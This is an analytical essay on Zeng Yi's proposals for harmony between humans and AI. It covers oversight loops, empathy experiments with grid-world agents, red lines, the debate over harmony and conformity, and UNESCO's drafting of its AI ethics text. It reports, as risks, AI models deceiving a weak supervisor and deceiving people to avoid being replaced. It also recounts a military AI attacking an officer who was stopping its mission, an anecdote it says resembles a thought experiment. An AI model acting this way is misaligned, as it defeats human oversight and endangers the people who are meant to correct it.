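The 2025 paper, which Zeng wrote with colleagues at his Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and elsewhere, is the most technical account of how humans and AI might reach harmony. It addresses how people can make AI much smarter than themselves follow their intentions, a problem OpenAI named "superalignment" in 2023. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards the answers that people rate highly, so it fails when people can no longer judge the answers. One proposed remedy is to let a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. Zeng and colleagues object that a strong model may deceive a weak supervisor, and that a true AGI might have no motive to keep learning from one.

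Their own proposal has an outer and an inner half. The outer half, external oversight, is a loop. An automated evaluator scores the AI's values on several dimensions, and interpretability tools trace each deviation to its cause inside the system. Automated red teaming deliberately searches for further bad behaviour. The system then corrects these faults, people revise its training signals, and the loop begins again. The safeguards have several levels, which change with the AI's stage of development and with society's values.

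The inner half is meant to give the AI a reason to behave well when nobody is checking. Zeng and colleagues take the order for building it from an account of how morality evolved in mammals, starting with care for offspring and extending to mates, kin and groups. The AI first needs a self, by which they mean a sense of its body, a store of its own experience, and knowledge of its abilities and the effects of its actions. It then learns to distinguish itself from others, infer what they think (theory of mind) and share what they feel (affective empathy). Moral intuition and moral reasoning should develop from these capacities.

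Zeng also draws on Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty. Zeng says an AI has neither good nor evil in it before training, and human data puts in both. Human feedback is supposed to teach it to tell them apart, but in his view, without a self, it processes information but doesn't understand anything.

This is also the argument for conscious AI, which the 2023 principles describe as capable of "safer decisions". Its weak point is the assumption that an AI that understands harm will avoid it, since torturers understand pain and still inflict it. A conscious AI might also come to value its own survival, and would then have something to lose if it were shut down. In the 2026 interview, Zeng links autonomous consciousness to thoughts that humans could hardly understand or control. He also mentions research in which current language models deceived people to avoid being replaced.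 If these models have no self, as he says, then a lack of consciousness does not make AI safe either.

Zeng and colleagues argue that oversight and empathy depend on each other, and they use theory of mind as an example. An AI that understands people can work out what they really want, but it can also mislead them more skilfully. Oversight therefore sets boundaries and priorities, especially in dilemmas where an AI's own sense of justice may differ from what people prefer. Empathy makes those boundaries mean something to the AI. Zeng and colleagues compare the work to teaching a child and want it done early, while people can still control AI.

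They do not explain how to combine the halves in one system. They want "inviolable red lines" but also want AI to use its own reasoning to reconstruct its safety boundaries as human values evolve. An engineer would need to know which boundaries the AI may move.

### Experiments with empathy

The paper's evidence comes from two experiments by Zeng's group, both on the inner half. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small grid world based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child drowning in it. A software agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It can smash vats next to it. If it walks into one, it is stuck for the rest of the episode, which gives it experience of being trapped. It neither gains nor loses points for rescuing anyone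 or smashing vats.

The agent also keeps a set of imaginary scores. Each score *Q* estimates how much the agent could gain from a situation if the rewards lay in randomly chosen places. An agent in a vat cannot go anywhere, so its prospects are usually poor wherever the rewards are. Before acting, the agent compares each action with doing nothing, and two quantities come out of the comparison:

- *R*_nse, a penalty for side effects, is the average loss in the agent's own imaginary scores.
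- *R*_emp, the empathy term, is the average change in the scores when the agent puts itself in the other's position.

With *R*_env for the ordinary points, the agent learns from

*R*_total = (*R*_env − α*R*_nse + β*R*_emp) / ((α + β)/2).

If both weights equal *w*, this reduces to *R*_env/*w* − *R*_nse + *R*_emp. A larger weight simply makes the agent's own task matter less. The results at the end of training show what each term adds:

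| Terms in the reward | Vats left intact, nobody trapped | Rescues, person off the direct route | Rescues, detour past an empty vat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.8% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Task and side effects | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Task and empathy | 0.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| All three | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The full agent smashed vats when somebody was inside and otherwise walked round them. In another layout, where the occupied vat blocked the way to the goal, the agent trained on its task alone also "rescued" the person 98.7 per cent of the time, because smashing the vat was a shortcut. An observer who saw only that layout would have thought the agent kind. The result supports Zeng's doubts about judging a mind by its behaviour, and it is a problem for overseers who have little other evidence.

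"Autonomous" in the title means that nobody rewarded rescue directly. But the researchers wrote the empathy term and chose its weight, and without it the agent hardly ever rescued anyone except by taking a shortcut. The empathy came from the designers, which counts against the hope that empathy arrives with intelligence. It amounts to a preference for leaving others with more options, and acting on it takes the agent only a few extra steps. Tong and colleagues concede that the setting is too simple and that their mechanism does not depend on understanding morality.

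Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, modelled shared feeling instead. Their agent uses a network of simulated spiking neurons to learn the link between its own distress and the outward signs of distress. When it perceives those signs in another agent, its distress neurons fire and suppress simulated dopamine. The agent learns to help because helping relieves this state. Agents helped others in a two-agent rescue, a multi-agent game and a test with robots, and those with more empathy gave up more of their own task.

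The researchers could raise or lower the level of empathy, so it was a design choice here too. Zhao and colleagues also point out that humans empathise more with relatives and members of their own group. If artificial empathy inherited that bias, a superintelligence might empathise most with other AIs.

### Ants

Zeng's argument for treating weaker life well is partly about what AI learns from humans. According to Yenching Academy, he told his audience in November 2025 that a generative AI asked about ants typically lists their uses, as medicine, animal feed or an ingredient in jam. He saw this as the human habit of dividing the world into users and used. He then asked those who feared superintelligence whether they had ever thought of protecting ants, over which people have the kind of overwhelming power that a superintelligence might have over humans. The 2023 principles include a more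 general version of this idea, that if humans cannot live in harmony with existing life, new and more intelligent life is less likely to live in harmony with them.

Tang Shiqi (2026), dean of international studies at Peking University, argues similarly in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* that domination and war among people will inevitably influence how AI thinks. This is plausible for systems that learn from human writing, but it is less certain that good conduct carries over. An AI might learn that humans protect ants without concluding that the strong should protect the weak, and a superintelligence able to discard human selfishness could discard human kindness too. The weaker side also cannot enforce the bargain, as people who spare ants get nothing back from them.

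*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds a formal reason for doubt. In its model of the two populations, natural selection favours some alignment of AI with humans, but not necessarily enough to sustain the human population as AI becomes abundant. *Eigenism* (2026) looks for a firmer basis in the AI's self-interest. An AI that shares a long private history with a particular person would protect that person as part of protecting itself, though this would do little for people without such a companion.

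Zeng and colleagues write that even if humans do their part, there is "no guarantee" that superintelligence will live in harmony with them. They claim that failure on either side would be enough to ruin that harmony. Treating weaker life decently is therefore a worthwhile precaution, but others are still needed.

### Red lines and human control

A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. In one of his later slides, Zeng demands "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control" and sets "Human Redlines" beside "AI Redlines". On the same slide, he asks whether human control could itself bring catastrophe and links to a project on military escalation. Red lines are meant to prevent the worst outcomes, and symbiosis is the further aim. Another slide puts risk prevention on the passive side and optimizing symbiosis on the active side.

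His public statements have since leaned towards control. At Yenching he wanted AI kept within prescribed boundaries, and described a military AI that tried to attack an officer who was stopping its mission. He called it a true case, but it closely resembles a story that a US Air Force colonel told in 2023 and soon afterwards said was a thought experiment. In January 2026 he called safety the first principle of superintelligence, compared it to a gene that no one can delete, and said it was better to slow down.

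In July 2026 he went further at the World Peace Forum in Beijing. Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports him as saying that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed, and that people must be able to control all AI systems. He said AI should assist people as a tool, and that they should never let it make their decisions because it can never be completely safe. Such fears are no longer unusual in official China. That November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop its own goals and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

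The idea of AI as a tool that must never decide for people is hard to reconcile with the 2023 idea of AI as a partner that would help write the laws. The timetable from Zeng's CGTN interview reconciles them most naturally, with AI as a tool now and perhaps a quasi-member later. The symbiosis principles fit this timetable because they apply only to AI that has reached AGI or superintelligence. But in July he spoke of controlling all AI systems, and he had already warned that superintelligence would be the hardest to control. As long as people keep the final decision, a superintelligence can advise on the laws but cannot be an equal in making them. Giving up that decision at some stage would cross the red line on Zeng's slide, and neither the 2023 principles nor the 2025 paper contains a test for when that would be safe.

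## Does harmony mean conformity? The objection and the answers, 2019 to 2026

Most of Zeng's later writing concerns peace between humans and machines, while the conformity objection concerns peace among humans and what happens to people who disturb it. The strongest form of the objection is that even a well-intentioned government has a reason to treat open disagreement as damage once it makes harmony a goal. AI makes that disagreement easier to find, with tools ranging from software that scans posts to cameras that read faces. If the drafters of a principle leave harmony undefined, whoever can enforce a definition will choose it. In China that is the state, whose censors were "harmonising" posts long before anyone wrote AI principles.

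This argument has to be pieced together from several writers. Most were not discussing the Beijing AI Principles, and some did not mean to criticise anyone.

### Where the charge comes from

In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) compare China's national governance principles of June 2019 with the requirements of the European Union's expert group. They describe harmony as an ideal balance that people reach through "the control of extreme passions to avoid conflicts". They write that a Confucian society does not tolerate disinformation because it spreads discord. They also find that "privacy" means different things in the two places. European rules protect personal data from companies and the state, while the Chinese guidelines protect it from companies and criminals, and "the state retains full access".

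Fung and Etienne offer this as a fairly sympathetic explanation. They describe a tradition of ruling for the people instead of by the people, cite surveys in which Chinese citizens say they trust their government, and compare the state's access to data with parents' access to their children's information. A critic could accept nearly all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. Parents stop looking when their children grow up, but citizens remain under the state's authority all their lives. Somebody also has to decide what counts as disinformation. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading rumours after he had warned colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19.

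Critics should be careful with the line about passions, because it is Fung and Etienne's interpretation of Confucian harmony. The harmony clause in the national principles concerns humans and machines and does not mention passions or conflict. Fung and Etienne also thought the Chinese principles were soft, with phrases such as "as much as possible", and did not expect them to lead to regulation. That is less reassuring now, because rules Chinese regulators issued in 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes *hexie*. A company building a chatbot for the Chinese market therefore has a legal reason to treat harmony as a limit on what the chatbot may write. BAAI did not make that rule, but it shows that a value can become legally binding even when it is vague.

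Other evidence concerns Confucian harmony in general, not Zeng's account of it. The engineering-ethics textbook that Heath quotes states the worry plainly, putting the group before the individual and harmony before conflict. *PICACO* (2025), a paper on steering language models towards several values at once, represents Confucianism with four values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard list of basic human values: Benevolence, Conformity, Tradition and Security. It links the harmony of society to Security and leaves out self-direction, Schwartz's value for independent thought. A model tuned to these four values would have little reason to side with a minister who contradicts his ruler, although Confucians have long counted such dissent as a duty. Researchers can therefore build the conformist reading into a model without any political motive.

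The charge that harmony means conformity is much weaker against the Beijing text itself, because a citizen cannot violate BAAI's clause on cooperation by complaining. TechNode complained of vagueness in 2019, which is a different fault, and You On AI Field Guide bases its claim that harmony outranks individual rights on the national principles.

### What Zeng and BAAI have offered in reply

The Beijing text, Zeng's 2020 slides and the account of his 2025 lecture at Yenching Academy contain no direct reply to the charge. Zeng may have answered it in one of his many interviews, some of which are in Chinese. The evidence below consists of remarks on other subjects from which a defender could build a reply.

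The line "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" on the 2020 slides comes closest to an answer, since it distinguishes harmony from sameness. But it comes without an explanation, and the differences around it on the slide are between races, countries and cultures. Zeng's view that sets of AI principles "complete each other" has a similar limit. He was defending variety among the organisations that write principles, and an organisation can welcome other organisations' documents while silencing its own members.

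In 2020 Zeng also co-wrote *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* with Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and others. It addresses a related objection, that East Asia and the West have values too different to work together. Zeng and his co-authors argue that misunderstanding explains more of the mistrust than people usually think, and that parties who disagree about abstract values can still agree on practical measures.

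Zeng took much the same position five years later. Yenching Academy reports him saying that global governance was at risk of failure and that countries should seek agreement on specific solutions "instead of pursuing a unified governance paradigm". His example was a technical standard that would let different systems for protecting privacy work together. Two governments could adopt such a standard and still disagree about what privacy is for. This is good evidence that Zeng does not want one philosophy of AI for the whole world. It fits the idea of harmony without sameness better than the phrase "Reduce Differences" on his 2020 slide does.

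The rest of his answer is less helpful to a dissenter. He said that 90 per cent of the content in language models is in English, so models like ChatGPT "cannot represent local values". He wanted each country to store its data at home and build its own datasets, with support from the United Nations, to protect its "cultural uniqueness". The problem is real, but his remedy treats culture as belonging to the country. Speakers of a minority language might find the national model as foreign as ChatGPT. Storing data at home also makes it safer from foreign companies but leaves it within easy reach of the domestic authorities, who in China have full access to it, according to Fung and Etienne.

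Under the 2023 symbiosis principles, humans and advanced AI should respect "diversity of intelligence". This would protect a slower or artificial mind from contempt, but it does not cover two people with the same kind of mind who disagree about a policy. The principles also say that humans and AI should respect each other's values and freedom to choose, which is more relevant to disagreement between people. It would be hard to justify granting that freedom to a machine and refusing it to a person. But the duty is written for relations between humans and AI, so a citizen who cited it against an official would be stretching it.

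Zeng's best evidence is about schools. On the 2020 slides he attacked systems that use cameras to read pupils' faces and emotions in class, and noted that they had appeared in China as well as in America and the EU. He wrote that pupils are supposed to improve their behaviour by observing, reflecting and learning, and that the cameras had changed how teachers and students deal with each other "in a bad and unreliable way". He imagined that a student whom AI had watched for eighteen years might reject AI as a profession, or might take revenge by inventing a technology to "save us from AI Surveillance".

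Here Zeng sided with the monitored pupils against a system that pushes them to behave alike, and he did so publicly, with BAAI's name listed under his own. The next slide, headed "And the other side?", lists bullying at school and online and links to articles on using AI against it, so he seems to have left room for some monitoring that protects children. In the same talk he also criticised the software that fines food-delivery riders for being slow and so pushes them into dangerous traffic. The slides do not mention police or censors, which are harder to criticise in China than schools and delivery companies.

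The slides also summarise a survey from the first months of the pandemic, whose report BAAI put on its website. Its 1,137 participants came from every province of China and ten other countries. They said they could not forget about privacy even in a pandemic, though they were more willing to give access to their facial data when there were serious security concerns. This qualifies Fung and Etienne's claim that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's access to their data. It also suggests that whoever declares a security concern can strongly influence how willing people are to share their data.

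### Wa and Ubuntu

The critic's strongest support in Zeng's own material is on his slide about the roots of harmony. Next to Confucian harmony he placed the Japanese idea of *wa*, written with the same character (和), and explained it as "a peaceful unity and conformity within a social group" whose members prefer the continuation of a harmonious community to their personal interests. He added no criticism. The later slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, repeat the explanation word for word, and the line about being different no longer appears in the text.

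In his defence, the explanation describes a Japanese idea, reads like an encyclopedia entry and serves to show that other cultures value harmony too. He could list the concept without endorsing all of it. Still, he left that word on the slide without comment, so he probably was not thinking about the conformity objection at all.

The third idea on the slide is Ubuntu, an African philosophy that Zeng sums up as "I am because we are". A person with Ubuntu belongs to a greater whole and is diminished when others are humiliated, tortured or oppressed. On this view, a community that crushes a dissenter harms itself and does not achieve harmony. Ubuntu gives Zeng a better reply than *wa* does, but not a complete one. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the argument that Ubuntu's collectivist basis conflicts with individual autonomy, and explains that in Ubuntu right actions connect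 people rather than separate them. By that standard, a whistleblower's disclosure could count as wrong, because it may well separate people for years.

Zeng explains *wa* as the member giving way to the group, while ubuntu is a warning to the group about what it does to the member. The two ideas imply different responses when a member refuses to give way, and Zeng does not choose between them on either set of slides.

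### How "harmony" came and went at UNESCO

States negotiated over the word "harmony" at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In March 2020 its director-general appointed Zeng and 23 other independent experts to draft a recommendation on the ethics of AI. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), the UNESCO working document they started from in April, proposed human rights, leaving no one behind and protection of the environment as the three foundational values.

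Five weeks later the experts had added "Living in harmony". UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) also named Zeng's HAIP in its preamble, among other initiatives, so the other experts probably knew his proposal, but this does not prove that he wrote the new value. The value's wording is closer to Ubuntu than to Confucius, because it treats every human as part of "a greater whole" that loses something whenever anyone in it does.

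A public consultation over the summer produced more than 50,000 comments. In the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), a committee of UN agencies asked for a shorter list of values, clearer concepts and closer alignment with a UN roadmap for AI that "promotes peace". The human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD, 2020) wanted subjective terms removed and gave "fairness", "moral values" and "quality of life" as examples. The committee did not mention the harmony value, and GPD did not include "harmony" in its examples.

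The experts kept it in September and extended it. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) says that living in harmony and peace requires a permanent search for relations that are free of conflict and tend towards consensus. A critic of harmony would fear this wording most, because some people start conflicts for good reasons. But a few paragraphs earlier, the experts wrote that "any homogenizing tendency should be monitored and addressed", and that nobody's beliefs, opinions or expressions should be restricted "in any way" during the life of an AI system.

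Forty-eight member states and two observers then sent comments, and UNESCO's secretariat worked them into the text early in 2021. By 30 April the draft referred to "just" societies, according to GPD's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), so the value's new title probably dates from this revision. The new title was in place by 25 June, in UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

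| Draft | Title of the value | What it asks people to seek | HAIP in the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2020 | None | – | Preamble not yet written |
| 15 May 2020 | Living in harmony | Avoiding conflict and violence | Yes |
| 7 September 2020 | Living in harmony and peace | "Non-conflictual, peaceful relations, tending towards consensus with others" | Yes |
| 25 June 2021 | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies | "Peaceful relations, tending towards care for others" | No |

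The June text also warns against AI that undermines "freedom and autonomous decision-making", which the September draft had not mentioned under this value. But the revisers also deleted the sentence about homogenising tendencies, and the words "in any way" from the protection of opinions, which does not fit well with the idea that the world's governments saw conformity in harmony and removed it. They also removed HAIP from the preamble, along with every other initiative that the earlier drafts had named, so its removal was not a judgement on Zeng.

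In its passage on this value, UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the official account of the negotiations, records that the United Kingdom asked for the source of the paragraph on human interconnectedness, and that the source was Ubuntu. The passage does not explain why "harmony" was removed, either.

The new title still contained undefined words. In August 2021 GPD's follow-up under the same title objected that states could interpret "just" subjectively, in ways that conflict with their duties under human rights law. Critics make the same objection to "harmony". UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives 23 November 2021 as the date the General Conference adopted it. Zeng does not seem to have minded the change, since his later slides quote the final wording beside Confucian harmony, *wa* and Ubuntu as another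 related idea.

### A dispute inside one country

Suppose a school in a Chinese city installs cameras that read pupils' emotions. Some parents object online, and an official deletes their posts because they disturb social harmony. The respect for difference that Zeng has expressed most often concerns differences between countries, cultures and kinds of mind. The parents and the official share all three, so it does not apply to their dispute.

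The parents can quote Zeng himself on the cameras and cite the Beijing text's clauses on privacy, autonomy and revoking data. They have far less to cite on the deleted posts. The Beijing harmony clause would neither justify nor forbid the deletion, and the official could treat the posts as a matter of societal security under the national principles.

UNESCO's Recommendation would help the parents more than any other text Zeng worked on. The June 2021 version still protects opinions and expressions, and it requires any limit on human rights to have a lawful basis and to be "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". Under that test, which "harmony" alone does not supply, the official would have to show that deleting the posts was necessary, not just that they had caused discord. However, states apply the Recommendation voluntarily. It also does not reveal Zeng's own view of dissent, because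 24 experts and then about a hundred governments worked on the wording.

It also matters who applies the test. The Beijing text names no judge for such a dispute. Fung and Etienne's account of Confucian government suggests that a wise and capable leadership would decide, but the parents are complaining about a decision by the authorities. The duty to remonstrate, which Chenyang Li stresses, would at least oblige the parents to speak up. A classical minister could speak up too, but the ruler decided whether to listen and whether to punish him. To protect the parents, an account of harmony would have to limit what the authorities may do to people after hearing them out, and neither the Beijing text nor Zeng's slides include such a limit.
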